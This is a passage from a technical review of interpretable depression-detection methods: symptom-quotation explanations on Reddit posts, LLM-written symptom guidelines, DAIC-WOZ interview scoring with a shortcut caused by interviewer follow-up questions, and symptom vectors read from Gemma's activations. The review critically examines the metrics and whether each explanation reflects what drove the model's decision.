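The 2024 system by Bao and colleagues checks whether a post contains evidence of any BDI-II symptom. If it finds any, it quotes the relevant passages as its explanation but doesn't name the symptom. For one post, the output is "positive" followed by two quotations, the first of which is "I absolutely hate myself".

Bao and colleagues built the system in two versions. In the single-step version, one model writes the label and then the quotations. The best single-step model, WT5, is based on T5, a language model that takes in text and produces text. In the two-step version, a classifier such as MentalBERT chooses the label and a separate T5 finds the quotations. Both versions learned from posts in which annotators had marked the relevant sentences. For comparison, Bao and colleagues also gave chat models 30 positive and 30 control examples in the prompt.

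The table shows results for the two datasets combined, with 223 symptom posts and 1,112 control posts in the test set. The paper calls the first score micro-F1, which is the same as accuracy when there are two possible labels.

| Model | Accuracy | Symptom posts found | Token F1 of quotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| WT5 | 0.95 | 209 | 0.50 |
| MentalBERT, then T5 | 0.96 | 211 | 0.45 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.91 | 200 | 0.19 |
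| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.45 | 215 | 0.17 |
| MentalMistral | 0.88 | 191 | 0.14 |

The accuracy figures look better than they are, because labelling every post negative would score 0.83. The control posts were also chosen at random, so most of them presumably had little to do with mental health. It is much easier to distinguish a complaint about insomnia from a post about a new phone than from a post about insomnia that has gone away.

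Accuracy is even more misleading when the training and test data differ. WT5 trained on PsySym and tested on BDI-Sen had an accuracy of 0.89 but found only 35 of the 72 symptom posts. These figures imply 37 missed posts and only about ten false positives, although the paper attributes the problem to false positives. The likely cause, also mentioned in the paper, is that PsySym covers only 14 symptoms of depression, so the model had never seen some of the 21 in BDI-Sen.

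Token F1 measures how many words a quotation shares with the passage the annotators marked. If they marked "I absolutely hate myself" and the model quotes "hate myself", precision is 2/2, recall is 2/4 and token F1 is 0.67. WT5 averaged 0.50, a substantial but incomplete overlap. Bao and colleagues also used ROUGE-L, which measures shared words in the same order, and BLEU, which counts matching runs of words. WT5 scored 0.57 on ROUGE-L and 0.54 on BLEU, the highest in the comparison.

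All three metrics penalise a model for quoting a different passage that is equally good evidence. This may happen often with PsySym, where annotators labelled separate sentences rather than whole posts. Human judgment is a useful check on these scores.

Two psychologists and a speech therapist read 209 of WT5's explanations and judged whether each gave evidence of a depressive symptom. Individually, they accepted 73%, 53% and 77% of the explanations, an average of 68%. In one rejected explanation, the model quoted a remark about being unable to avoid thoughts of someone's death. The topic is close to suicidal thoughts, but the experts found no information about that symptom in the remark.

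The three experts often disagreed. They all accepted 86 explanations and all rejected 25, but they split on the other 98, nearly half. Pairs of experts agreed on 69% of the explanations on average. Chance alone would produce about 55% agreement, given how often each expert accepted an explanation.

The number of explanations evaluated also equals the number of symptom posts WT5 correctly found, so the evaluation seems to have left out the posts WT5 flagged by mistake. At an accuracy of 0.95, there were about 50 of these. A clinician using the system would see explanations for them too, and if none were relevant, the share of useful explanations would fall from 68% to about 54%.

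### Whether the quotation explains the decision

The experts' ratings measure how often WT5 found real evidence of a symptom, but not whether that evidence led to the label. In the two-step version, T5 receives no information about how MentalBERT reached its decision. If researchers replaced MentalBERT with a classifier that flagged posts by their length, T5 would produce the same quotations for any post that both classifiers flagged.

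The label and the quotation could be more closely connected in WT5, since one network produces both. But it writes "positive" before the quotation, so the written quotation can't have influenced the label. The network may use the same internal information for both, or it may have learned two separate skills, producing the label and finding the sentence annotators would mark.

Some of the results suggest that a model can become good at classifying posts without becoming good at pointing to the evidence. When Bao and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-Instruct on symptom data to create MentalMistral, accuracy rose from 0.45 to 0.88, but token F1 fell from 0.17 to 0.14. With 200 training examples, the non-chat models could classify posts with a score above 0.9, but their explanations kept improving until there were about 2,000 examples.

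Restricting explanations to quotations reduces the risk that the model will invent evidence. GPT-3.5's explanations failed to match the original text exactly in only 1.5% of cases. But a quoted sentence may not have influenced the prediction.

An erasure test would be easy here because the explanation already identifies the words to delete. Suppose WT5 flags a post and quotes "My short-term memory is terrible". If the label stays positive without that sentence, and the rest of the post contains no other symptom, the decision depended on something else. Bao and colleagues do not report such a test. They could also have one model select a passage first and then give the classifier only that passage, so that it could not use anything else in the post.

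Bao and colleagues' discussions with experts suggested that free-text explanations, like those one expert would give another, might be more useful. For *ReDSM5* (2025), a licensed psychologist marked sentences that supported or contradicted each of the nine DSM-5 symptoms and wrote a short clinical reason for each decision. A model trained on these reasons could learn to explain why "No insomnia since I changed shifts" counts against a symptom. But it would be learning the psychologist's reasons, and could write them convincingly even if something else had determined its own answer.

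### Turning examples into guidelines

The written guidelines that gave Gemma 3 4B its best score in the 2026 paper by Bao and colleagues come from a method called Symptom Induction. It works in two stages:

1. For each BDI-II symptom, a larger model, Gemma 3 27B, reads up to 15 sentences that show the symptom and an equal number that don't. It writes a short guideline.
2. A smaller model receives the symptom's definition, the guideline and a new sentence, and answers yes or no.

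The negative examples mix unrelated sentences with the difficult ones about other, past or hypothetical symptoms. Each guideline has the same five parts. An invented one for sleep might read:

- **Question:** Does the writer report a problem with, or change in, their own sleep?
- **Counts:** Lying awake, waking too early, sleeping much more than usual.
- **Does not count:** Someone else's sleep, a past episode, a problem that has gone away.
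- **Vocabulary:** Insomnia, awake, oversleeping.
- **Edge case:** Staying up late by choice does not count.

A model that followed this guideline would accept the post about the fourth night and reject the other three. The real guideline for loss of energy relies on words such as "tired, fatigue, drained", which helps explain the confusion with tiredness.

Bao and colleagues compared the guidelines with zero-shot prompting, which gives the model only the definition; in-context learning, which adds labelled examples to the prompt; and fine-tuning, which uses the examples to adjust the model itself. The guidelines gave the highest weighted F1 for six of the eight models. Fine-tuning scored higher for Phi-4 Mini (0.311 against 0.277), and zero-shot prompting scored 0.001 higher for the smallest Llama model. In-context learning scored lower than zero-shot prompting for every model.

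These are some of the F1 scores for Gemma 3 4B on BDI-Sen:

| Symptom | Definition only | Examples | Fine-tuning | Guideline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crying | 0.556 | 0.088 | 0.345 | 0.714 |
| Loss of pleasure | 0.154 | 0.224 | 0.120 | 0.508 |
| Suicidal thoughts | 0.318 | 0.238 | 0.341 | 0.500 |
| Sadness | 0.455 | 0.309 | 0.463 | 0.469 |
| Changes in sleeping pattern | 0.333 | 0.235 | 0.500 | 0.400 |
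| Tiredness or fatigue | 0.462 | 0.162 | 0.333 | 0.353 |
| Guilty feelings | 0.059 | 0.032 | 0.118 | 0.071 |
| Loss of energy | 0.000 | 0.051 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Average of all 21 | 0.214 | 0.110 | 0.204 | 0.302 |

The guidelines helped most with loss of pleasure and concentration difficulty. The score for concentration difficulty rose from 0.222 with the definition alone to 0.500 with the guideline. For tiredness, the model did worse with the guideline than with the definition.

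Individual rows are not very reliable, because the test set has only 122 symptom labels spread over 21 symptoms. Loss of interest in sex has only one positive sentence. If a symptom has two positive sentences and the model finds one and gives one false alarm, F1 is 0.50. If the model also found the other sentence, F1 would be 0.80.

The paper acknowledges that the comparison also favours the guidelines because the model that wrote them, Gemma 3 27B, is larger than any of the models doing the classification. Some of the gain may come from the larger model's knowledge. Testing Gemma 3 4B with guidelines it wrote itself would show how much. These scores also do not set a limit for language models in general, since much larger ones may do better with the definition alone.

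More data might help with the rare symptoms. Kang and colleagues used a language model to write 18,254 example sentences covering each symptom in both clinical and everyday language. Models trained only on these examples did about as well on three depression datasets as models trained on real posts. The labels in such data reflect how a language model portrays a symptom, so testing still requires real sentences labelled by people.

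The guidelines are unusual explanations because they exist before the model sees the post. A clinician can read the rule for sleep, disagree with it and change it without retraining the model. But the model answers only yes or no, which doesn't show which part of the guideline it applied to a particular sentence, or whether it applied any. Researchers could test this by deleting the line about past episodes and checking whether the model then answers yes to "I had awful insomnia in 2014".

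### Transfer to other disorders

Bao and colleagues also tested Gemma 3 4B on PsySym's sentences about depression, bipolar disorder and eating disorders, keeping the guidelines from BDI-Sen. These are the average F1 scores:

| Disorder | Definition only | Examples | Fine-tuning | Guideline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depression | 0.594 | 0.428 | 0.574 | 0.598 |
| Bipolar disorder | 0.501 | 0.412 | 0.517 | 0.522 |
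| Eating disorders | 0.351 | 0.412 | 0.386 | 0.422 |

The guidelines score highest each time, but by no more than 0.010. Guidelines learned from depressed people can also be a disadvantage for other disorders. On appetite changes in eating disorders, the guideline scored 0.623, while the other three methods scored between 0.790 and 0.882. The guideline may have described appetite too narrowly, although it also scored lowest on appetite in depression.

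The crying guideline is a more extreme case. It had the best score of any guideline on BDI-Sen, 0.714, but scored 0.083 on PsySym's depression sentences and zero on those about bipolar disorder. The mapping between the two datasets' symptoms may explain this. Bao and colleagues matched 14 PsySym symptoms to 21 BDI-II items, so some PsySym labels must stand for more than one item. If sentences about depressed mood count as correct answers for crying, a model that selects only sentences mentioning crying will miss most of them, even though it is following its guideline.

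The same overlap could make other items look easier. On PsySym, the model scored 0.778 for tiredness and 0.779 for loss of energy using only the definitions, whereas on BDI-Sen it scored zero for loss of energy. If one PsySym label covers both items, the model doesn't have to tell them apart.

### "Libido, pls come back!"

PsySym includes the sentence "Libido, pls come back!", which its annotators matched to loss of libido and marked as present. An attention map might give "Libido" a weight of 0.6, and a scale-guided method might give the sentence a similarity of 0.6 to an item about interest in sex. Both numbers could be the same for "My libido is back!", because neither measures whether the writer reports the symptom. A model trained on symptom labels predicts whether the writer reports a loss of libido, so researchers can compare its prediction with the annotators' label. Over thousands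 of sentences, they can measure how often the model confuses loss with recovery.

Even when the answer is correct, a clinician can't tell from the sentence whether the problem has lasted three days or three years, how much it bothers the writer, or whether it began with a new antidepressant. People who take the BDI-II rate how much their interest in sex has changed, but the annotators had only the writer's joke to judge from. Loss of libido also isn't one of the nine DSM symptoms of depression, so this writer could have it severely and still meet none of the criteria.

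## Scoring clinical interviews with language models

Someone who labels a Reddit sentence for symptoms usually has only that sentence. In a recorded interview study, participants can talk about their lives and then rate their own symptoms, so researchers can compare a model's symptom scores with the participants' answers. Most of this work uses DAIC-WOZ (Distress Analysis Interview Corpus – Wizard of Oz), a set of 189 interviews with US veterans and other people from the Los Angeles area.

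### Interviews with Ellie

Participants sat alone and talked to Ellie, an animated interviewer on a screen. Two clinicians in another room controlled her and chose her questions in real time, according to *Automatic depression severity assessment with deep learning using parameter-efficient tuning*. Ellie had 191 possible prompts. The interviews began with small talk about hobbies and background, moved on to sleep, mood and any history of depression or trauma, and finished with easy questions to avoid leaving participants upset.

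Participants also filled in the PHQ-8, which is the PHQ-9 without the question about death and self-harm. Totals run from 0 to 24, and participants who score 10 or more are labelled depressed. *Can Conversational Temporal Dynamics Improve Depression Detection in Dyads?* (2026) points out that these labels come from screening scores, not diagnoses. The official split has 107 interviews for training, 35 for development and 47 for testing.

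The transcripts don't cover all eight symptoms equally well. In *Analyzing Symptom-based Depression Level Estimation through the Prism of Psychiatric Expertise*, Agarwal, Milintsevich and colleagues had three psychiatrists fill in the PHQ-8 for each participant using only the transcript. The psychiatrists could score depressed mood in 188 interviews and sleep in 179, but concentration in only 48, appetite in 47 and movement in 10. A model that scores appetite for every participant therefore has too little evidence to do so in about three quarters of the transcripts.

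Even where the psychiatrists gave a score, it often differed from the participant's own. For depressed participants in the test set, the average difference was 0.6 points for sleep and 1.1 for feelings of failure, on a scale from 0 to 3.

### Twenty-three ratings and a regression

*Interpretable depression assessment using a large language model* (Lee, Han and Woo, 2026) splits the scoring into two steps. First, the language model Llama 3.1 70B reads the whole interview and answers 23 questions about it, one at a time, each with a number from 0 ("not at all") to 10 ("extremely"). A linear regression then turns the 23 ratings into a predicted PHQ-8 score.

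Eight questions follow the PHQ-8, such as how much the participant "expresses" trouble with sleep. Five are about language:

- positive sentiment
- negative sentiment
- focus on oneself
- focus on the present
- how well the person tells similar emotions apart

The other ten are about cognitive distortions, habits of thought that cognitive behavioural therapy tries to change. They are mindreading, catastrophizing, all-or-nothing thinking, emotional reasoning, labelling, mental filter (dwelling on the negative details), overgeneralization, personalization, "should" statements and disqualifying the positive.

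Lee and colleagues used 186 of the interviews, leaving out three that lacked Ellie's side of the conversation. They fitted the regression on 140 and tested it on 46. They measured the mean absolute error, which is the average distance between the predicted and actual scores. They also tried the regression with other sets of ratings:

| Ratings given to the regression | Number | Mean absolute error |
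|---|---|---|
| All factors | 23 | 2.91 |
| PHQ-8 symptoms only | 8 | 2.97 |
| Language only | 5 | 3.40 |
| Cognitive distortions only | 10 | 3.60 |
| Overall severity, asked directly | 1 | 3.51 |
| Unrelated topics, such as music and food | 10 | 5.12 |

The best earlier text-based model in the comparison had an error of 3.46. On 86 interviews from E-DAIC, an extended version of the dataset in which a computer program controls Ellie, the error was 2.86. An error of about 3 points still matters near the cutoff, because a model can predict a score of 9 for someone whose true score is 12.

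The last row of the table is a kind of control that the tests of PSAT and HSNPL lacked. Unrelated questions do much worse, so the content of the questions matters. But the 15 factors that aren't symptoms lower the error by only 0.06. Rewording the prompt changed the error more, raising it from 2.91 to 3.22.

### One prediction, step by step

The regression uses this formula:

predicted score = b₀ + Σₖ bₖ (rₖ − mₖ) / sₖ

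Here rₖ is the participant's rating on factor k, and mₖ and sₖ are the mean and standard deviation of that rating in the training interviews. Each weight bₖ is the number of points the prediction changes when the rating rises by one standard deviation. The constant b₀ is the average PHQ-8 score in the training interviews.

The numbers below are invented. Suppose b₀ is 6.5 and a participant has average ratings on 19 of the factors, which therefore contribute nothing. The other four are:

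| Factor | Rating | Mean | Standard deviation | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depressed mood | 7 | 4 | 2 | 1.6 | +2.4 |
| Sleep trouble | 8 | 4 | 2.5 | 1.0 | +1.6 |
| Positive sentiment | 3 | 5 | 2 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Appetite trouble | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0.2 | −0.1 |

The predicted score is 6.5 + 2.4 + 1.6 + 0.5 − 0.1 = 10.9, just above the cutoff. With an average sleep rating, it would have been 9.3, just below it. Anyone with the weights can check this by hand. The regression uses only the ratings, so the table is a complete and faithful account of this step.

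The paper's main text reports structure coefficients instead of these weights. A structure coefficient is the correlation between a factor and the predicted score across participants. The five strongest are depressed mood (0.89), negative sentiment (0.83), sleep trouble (0.82), positive sentiment (−0.82) and mental filter (0.82).

Lee and colleagues prefer structure coefficients because the ratings are correlated, which makes individual weights hard to interpret. If two factors always got the same rating, weights of 1.5 and 0.5 would give the same predictions as 0.5 and 1.5. But a factor with a weight of zero can still have a high structure coefficient if it rises and falls with factors that the regression uses. Explaining one person's score therefore requires the weights, because structure coefficients describe the pattern across a group.

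### Where an 8 for sleep comes from

The first step is much harder to check because Llama computes each rating with 70 billion parameters and returns only the number. A clinician who doubts the 8 for sleep trouble has to search the transcript for a reason, and even a convincing passage may not be what produced the rating. The clinician could ask Llama for an explanation, but Lee and colleagues note that such explanations often don't reflect how the model produced its answer. Other researchers try to read symptoms from a model's internal activations.

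Lee and colleagues compared some of the ratings with outside measures. Seven of the eight symptom ratings correlated significantly with the participants' own answers to the matching PHQ-8 items. The exception was movement, which is hard to judge from text. Three of four language ratings matched counts from a standard word-counting program. The fourth, self-focus, did not, and 137 of the 140 training interviews got the same self-focus rating, 8. The researchers had no outside measure for the ten distortions or for telling emotions apart, and no clinician checked any of the ratings.

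A correlation between the sleep rating and the sleep answer is encouraging, but it could come from a halo effect like the one suspected in HSNPL's answers, with Llama mostly rating how depressed the person seemed overall. The structure coefficients show that the ratings do overlap. Mood and sleep correlate with the same prediction at 0.89 and 0.82, so they must correlate with each other at 0.47 or more.

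That overlap may be real, since low mood and bad sleep often occur together. To find out, researchers could check whether the sleep rating matches the sleep answer better than the other seven answers. They could also delete the passage about sleep and ask Llama all 23 questions again. If the sleep rating fell from 8 to 1 and the others barely changed, the rating would be specific to sleep.

### RED: passages from the interview

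RED shows the clinician passages from the interview as well as scores. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Depression Detection in Clinical Interviews with Personalized Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, built it on retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program finds relevant text and a language model answers from it. (They are a different team from those behind DKDD and the scale-guided screening.) RED works as follows:

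1. GPT-4o summarises the participant's background and uses it to write a question for each PHQ-8 item. A participant who works nights might get a different question about sleep from a student.
2. A program compares the question with passages from the interview and retrieves the closest one. A language model decides whether there is enough evidence to judge the symptom, and if not, the program retrieves another.
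3. GPT-4o assesses each symptom from the passages.
4. RED picks out major events in the participant's life and looks up similar situations in COKE, a collection of typical thoughts and feelings in social situations. GPT-4o then revises the scores and adds them up.

Because the passages are copied from the transcript, they can't contain invented quotations. They also limit what GPT-4o can use, so they are more closely tied to the prediction than a quotation found afterward. But the fourth step adds information that isn't about the participant. The prompt asks GPT-4o to consider each event by "thinking expansively about its potential psychological impact", so a participant who mentions a divorce could get a higher score for symptoms that divorced people often have.

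RED reached a macro-F1 of 90.0% on the 35 development interviews, compared with 78.9% for simply giving GPT-4o the transcript. To get this result, Zhang and colleagues lowered the cutoff score for depression from 10 to 8, arguing that interviews often miss symptoms such as appetite, so the totals are too low. The reason is sound, but if they chose 8 by looking at the same 35 interviews, the result is too optimistic. With so few interviews, one more correct label raises accuracy by almost three percentage points.

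Zhang and colleagues tested the explanations against passages that the psychiatrists in Agarwal and colleagues' study had highlighted as relevant to their judgment. With ten passages per interview, RED's retrieval had a precision of 86.8% and a recall of 80.2%. Recall fell to 69.0% when RED used the same questions for everyone instead of tailoring them.

High precision may be easy to achieve here. The psychiatrists marked an average of 36 spans per interview, including signs that someone was not depressed, and the training interviews average 57 exchanges. If a passage counts as correct whenever it contains a marked span, random passages would often be correct too, but Zhang and colleagues don't report how random passages score. Passage length also matters. The appendix gives it as 500 tokens (words or parts of words), but by the appendix's own count the average interview has only about 1,400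 to 1,500, so ten passages of that length would cover all of it. The passages actually used must be shorter, because otherwise recall would be close to 100%.

Only one psychiatrist marked each interview, and the marks aren't labeled by symptom. Agreement with the marks makes RED's passages plausible, but it doesn't show that the passages determined the score or that RED matched them to the right PHQ-8 items.

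Zhang and colleagues also describe one participant, number 409, who had a PHQ-8 score of exactly 10 and a past diagnosis of depression. RED gave depressed mood a score of 1 because the participant had sought help and felt much better. Many of the systems for social media posts fail to distinguish past from present in this way. RED labelled the participant correctly, but only four of its eight symptom scores matched the participant's own.

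The newer *Dep-LLM* (Lyu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) replaces the retrieved passages with written reasons. A language model assesses five themes, including family, work and medical history, and the system gives more weight to reasons that the model wrote with greater certainty. Low certainty about the next word is a useful warning sign, but a model can also write a false statement with high certainty.

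### PsyGAT: an interview as a graph

PsyGAT treats the interview as a chain of utterances. Each utterance is a node with two parts, a vector for the text and the numbers for PsyGAT's eight kinds of evidence. Most of these numbers are 1 if the evidence is present and 0 if it isn't. An edge links each utterance to the next and records how the eight numbers change:

eₜ = pₜ₊₁ − pₜ

Here pₜ holds the eight numbers for utterance t. If someone mentions hopelessness and then changes the subject, the edge's value for hopelessness is −1. A graph attention network combines neighbouring nodes and edges, and a final layer predicts whether the participant is depressed.

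The graph therefore represents the order of a conversation lasting minutes, not the course of an illness over weeks. If a participant described last night's insomnia first and a childhood episode of depression ten minutes later, PsyGAT would place the childhood episode after the insomnia.

Unlike the regression, PsyGAT can make predictions without relying on the symptoms, because its network also receives the text vectors. The published comparisons don't include a version without the eight numbers, so they don't show how much the symptom evidence contributes.

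*Psychologically-Grounded Graph Modeling for Interpretable Depression Detection* reports a macro-F1 of 89.99% for PsyGAT on the 35 development interviews. The scores for the two groups are 84.96% and 93.02%, which average 88.99%, so one of the three reported numbers must be wrong. On E-DAIC, PsyGAT's macro-F1 was 71.37%.

PsyGAT's training data and inputs also complicate the result. The developers added 992 interviews written by a language model to the 107 real ones for training. In their charts, F1 was about 63% when PsyGAT was trained only on the real DAIC-WOZ interviews and about 83% when it was trained only on the synthetic ones, so much of its performance comes from a language model's portrayal of depressed people. PsyGAT also assigns each participant one of four "personas", whose descriptions include the severity of symptoms. The paper doesn't explain how real participants get their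 personas. If the choice depends on how depressed they seem, the network receives part of the answer as input.

The explanations come from a separate model, Causal-PsyGAT. When an utterance shows a symptom, this model ranks nearby utterances by how likely they are to have contributed to the symptom. The developers trained it after the classifier was finished, and it has no effect on the prediction. Its rankings therefore offer an explanation of the symptom but not of why PsyGAT labelled the person depressed.

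They tested it by checking how high it ranked the utterance that annotators had marked as the cause:

| | Causal-PsyGAT | GPT-5 | Random order of six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked cause ranked first | 46.1% | 32.5% | 16.7% |
| In the top three | 87.9% | 58.4% | 50.0% |
| In the top five | 99.0% | 62.9% | 83.3% |

The chance rates in the last column aren't in the paper. They are based on the window used for these results, which contains six candidates, three utterances on each side, and they assume that one of the six is the marked cause. The 99.0% top-five score is much less impressive when chance is 83.3%. GPT-5 scored below chance in the top five, which suggests that it had a longer list to choose from or didn't always name five. The paper's running text gives a different figure for the first row, 55.6%.

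Causal-PsyGAT clearly does better than chance at finding the marked utterance, but "cause" is a strong word for what it finds. The window includes utterances that come after the symptom, and the paper doesn't identify the annotators. If someone mentions a divorce a minute before mentioning insomnia, the divorce may have caused the insomnia, but a transcript can't establish that.

### What Ellie's questions reveal

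All these systems can use Ellie's side of the conversation. Burdisso, Reyes-Ramírez and colleagues (2024), in *DAIC-WOZ*, asked how well a model could do with nothing else. They trained two kinds of model, each once on only the participants' words and once on only Ellie's. One was Longformer, a transformer for long texts. The other was a graph convolutional network (GCN), which connects interviews through the words they contain. These are the macro-F1 scores on the development interviews:

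| Model | Participants' words | Ellie's words |
|---|---|---|
| Longformer | 0.72 | 0.84 |
| GCN | 0.85 | 0.88 |

Both models identified depressed participants better without the participants' words as input. Labelling someone depressed only if both GCNs predicted depression raised the score to 0.90, at the time the highest reported for text from this dataset.

Burdisso and colleagues found the reason by inspecting the GCN, which gives each word a probability of belonging to the depressed group. They plotted where the words that pointed to depression occurred in each interview. These words were spread throughout the participants' speech, but in Ellie's they clustered in a narrow band after the halfway point, where she asks about past mental health problems.

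Ellie may ask any participant whether they have ever been diagnosed with depression. If they say yes, she asks follow-up questions such as "do you still go to therapy now". A model can therefore infer the answer from the follow-up without using the participant's reply. In interview 381, the participant recalls being diagnosed at about age ten and stopping therapy as a teenager. The GCN relied on only four of Ellie's questions and did not use the one about diagnosis, since that question alone doesn't reveal the answer.

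The plots suggested a shortcut, which Burdisso and colleagues tested by changing the input. Longformer scored 0.84 both with all of Ellie's prompts and with only the second half, but 0.60 with only the first half.

The follow-up questions leak the label much as anchor posts do on Twitter. A past diagnosis is relevant to depression, but the model is using the interviewer's reaction to it. The shortcut would fail with an interviewer who asked everyone about therapy. Even with Ellie's turns removed, a model could still rely on the participants' own statements about a diagnosis.

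This makes older scores on DAIC-WOZ hard to compare. In Burdisso and colleagues' survey of published results, text models that used only participants' words scored between 0.60 and 0.84, while those that also used Ellie's scored between 0.77 and 0.86. Researchers had often credited such gains to the context that questions provide. Context may explain some of the gain, because "yes, I do" means little without the question, but researchers have to rule out the shortcut before claiming that it does.

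The follow-up study *When Consistency Becomes Bias* (Watawana, Burdisso and colleagues, 2026) found the same problem in E-DAIC and, more strongly, in an Italian dataset, where Longformer scored 0.98 from the interviewer's words and 0.79 from the participants'. On the official DAIC-WOZ test interviews, the GCN scored 0.62 with Ellie's words and 0.59 with the participants', down from 0.88 and 0.85 on the development set. Longformer's test score was higher with the participants' words (0.68) than with Ellie's (0.53), so not every model benefits from the shortcut on new interviews.

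The drop is a reason for caution about any score from the 35 development interviews, including those of RED and PsyGAT, which have no published result on the test set. PsyGAT seems to depend little on Ellie's questions in DAIC-WOZ, since adding them raised its macro-F1 only from 86.90% to 87.31%. On E-DAIC, adding them raised it more, from 65.91% to 69.44%.

Lee and colleagues did use the test interviews, but they gave Llama Ellie's questions along with the answers. Their good result on E-DAIC doesn't rule out the shortcut, because Ellie asks similar follow-ups there. Suppose the questions about therapy raised the depressed mood rating in the worked example from 5 to 7. Without those questions, the prediction would fall from 10.9 to 9.3, and the participant would no longer count as depressed. Yet the regression would attribute the extra 1.6 points to depressed mood. Running Llama again on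 transcripts without the follow-up questions would show whether they affect its ratings.

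## Symptom directions inside a language model

A clinician who reads Llama's rating of 8 for sleep trouble sees only the result of a long calculation. In *Interpretable Symptom Vectors for Depression in a Large Language Model*, Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) instead use numbers from partway through such a calculation. They record what Google's Gemma-3-27B computes while it processes a text and, without having the model answer any questions, turn this into scores for three groups of symptoms: mood (including guilt and poor concentration), somatic symptoms (sleep, appetite, energy and movement) and suicidality.

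### From clinical descriptions to vectors

Gemma splits a text into tokens and keeps a list of 5,376 numbers for each one. Its 62 blocks, one after another, add their results to these lists. Researchers call the lists the residual stream and the numbers at any one point activations.

Zhu and colleagues took 51 excerpts from six clinical instruments, including the DSM-5 and the PHQ-9. Two psychiatrists sorted them into 19 about mood, 24 about somatic symptoms and 8 about suicidality. Averaging the activations for the excerpts in each group gave that group's vector.

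Differences in style can distort such averages. In a pilot, one instrument differed from the others because it used bulleted lists. The researchers therefore had Claude Opus 4 rewrite every text as third-person prose, then checked the results. The rewriting also removed the questionnaires' severity ratings, so the vectors contain no scale from mild to severe.

To choose a layer, they calculated a pseudo-F at 63 points, one before the first block and one after each block. The pseudo-F compares the distance between groups with the spread within them. They excluded layers where the groups differed clearly in spread, because that can raise the pseudo-F by itself. The highest remaining value was 6.91, at layer 21, where the three groups account for about 22% of the variation among the excerpts.

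The choice of layer 21 also depends on how one measures distance. Three of the eight measures, which all used unscaled activations, peaked there. When the researchers scaled the activations to equal length, the same three peaked at layer 35.

### Projecting a new text

To score a new text, Zhu and colleagues average its activations at layer 21 and compare the result with the three vectors. For a simplified example with only two of the vectors and two numbers in each, suppose the mood vector is (4, 1), the somatic vector is (4, 2) and the new text's average is (4, 1.75).

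The simplest projection multiplies the matching numbers, adds them up and divides by the squared length of the symptom vector:

mood: (4 × 4 + 1 × 1.75) / (4² + 1²) = 17.75/17 = 1.04

somatic: (4 × 4 + 2 × 1.75) / (4² + 2²) = 19.5/20 = 0.98

These scores are almost equal because the vectors and the text all share the 4. Zhu and colleagues correct for the overlap by finding how much of each vector is needed to build the text:

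a (4, 1) + b (4, 2) = (4, 1.75)

The first numbers give a + b = 1 and the second give a + 2b = 1.75, so a = 0.25 and b = 0.75. The text is now clearly closer to the somatic descriptions. With three vectors of 5,376 numbers there is usually no exact solution, so the method finds the closest one:

β = G⁺ V c

Here c is the text's vector, V holds the three symptom vectors, and G holds the products of each pair of symptom vectors. G⁺ is the pseudoinverse of G, a form of inverse that exists even when two of those vectors are parallel. The result, β, contains one coefficient per symptom group.

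A negative coefficient doesn't mean that the symptom is absent. If the text were (4, 2.25), its coefficients would be −0.25 for mood and 1.25 for somatic symptoms, but it wouldn't necessarily be cheerful.

A small change in the text can also have a large effect. In the example, changing 1.75 to 2.25 moved each coefficient by 0.5. The condition number of G indicates how sensitive the coefficients can be to such changes. It is 1 for perpendicular vectors of equal length, about 84 in the example and 14,612 for the real vectors, which are nearly parallel. Zhu and colleagues use the pseudoinverse to deal with this, but G has an ordinary inverse here, and the pseudoinverse is equal to it. The coefficients therefore remain just as sensitive unless their software discards the smallest differences between the vectors.

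### Agreement with clinicians' labels

The main test used 423 other texts, 141 per group. They came from William Styron's memoir of depression, a clinical handbook and the Reddit posts in ReDSM5. Two psychiatrists had labelled the book excerpts, and a psychologist had labelled the posts. These are the median coefficients:

| Label | Mood coefficient | Somatic coefficient | Suicidality coefficient |
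|---|---|---|---|
| Mood | −0.08 | 0.22 | 0.85 |
| Somatic | −0.64 | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| Suicidality | −0.74 | 0.34 | 1.40 |

In each column, the group with the matching label has the highest median. Zhu and colleagues say this preserves the clinicians' rank ordering, but the clinicians had sorted the texts by topic and hadn't rated severity. Also, only first place is consistent. On the mood axis, suicidality ranked second for the original excerpts and last for the new texts.

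A clinician with one patient's text would read across a row, where the results are much worse. The suicidality coefficient is the highest in all three rows, so picking the largest coefficient would label a typical text about sleep or guilt as being about suicide. A cutoff on the suicidality coefficient would also misclassify many texts, because a quarter of the somatic texts scored 1.28 or more and a quarter of the suicidality texts scored 0.95 or less.

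The medians in each row add up to between 0.99 and 1.01, probably because the vectors and the text share a large common part, which is also why the coefficients in the worked example add up to 1. If so, a text can score higher on one group of symptoms only by scoring lower on another, and the total doesn't indicate how ill the person is.

The sources of the texts are another problem, because all the mood texts come from the two books, while 62% of the somatic texts and 75% of the suicidality texts come from Reddit. As the share of Reddit posts rises, the medians rise on the suicidality axis and fall on the mood axis. The vectors may therefore partly separate Reddit from books, even after the rewriting. The somatic axis doesn't follow this pattern, which is better evidence that at least one vector responds to symptoms. Separate results for each source would help show how much the vectors reflect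 symptoms rather than sources.

The test also doesn't include texts that deny a symptom. A text that says someone no longer thinks about suicide might score high on suicidality, because the test's handbook passages often describe depression in general and still count as correct matches.

### What an AUC of 0.789 allows

Any text, even one about shopping, gets three coefficients, so Zhu and colleagues wanted a way to screen out text that isn't depressive. They created a single depression vector by averaging the three symptom vectors and subtracting the average for nine cheerful or hopeful excerpts from sources including Tolstoy and the US Constitution. A text's score is the cosine similarity between its activations and this vector.

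The score had an AUC of 0.789 on the 423 depressive texts and 423 descriptions of happy moments, which means the depressive text scored higher in about 79% of pairs containing one text of each kind. For example, if three depressive texts scored 0.24, 0.23 and 0.21, and three happy ones scored 0.22, 0.20 and 0.19, the depressive text would score higher in eight of the nine pairs, so the AUC would be 0.89.

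An AUC of 0.789 shows a clear difference between the groups, but Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't enough to judge individual texts. The groups' median scores were 0.229 and 0.218. If both sets of scores followed bell curves of equal width, the best cutoff would classify about 71% of each group correctly. Among 1,000 texts, 100 of them depressive, it would flag 71 depressive texts and 261 others, and reject 29 depressive texts before anyone looked at their symptoms.

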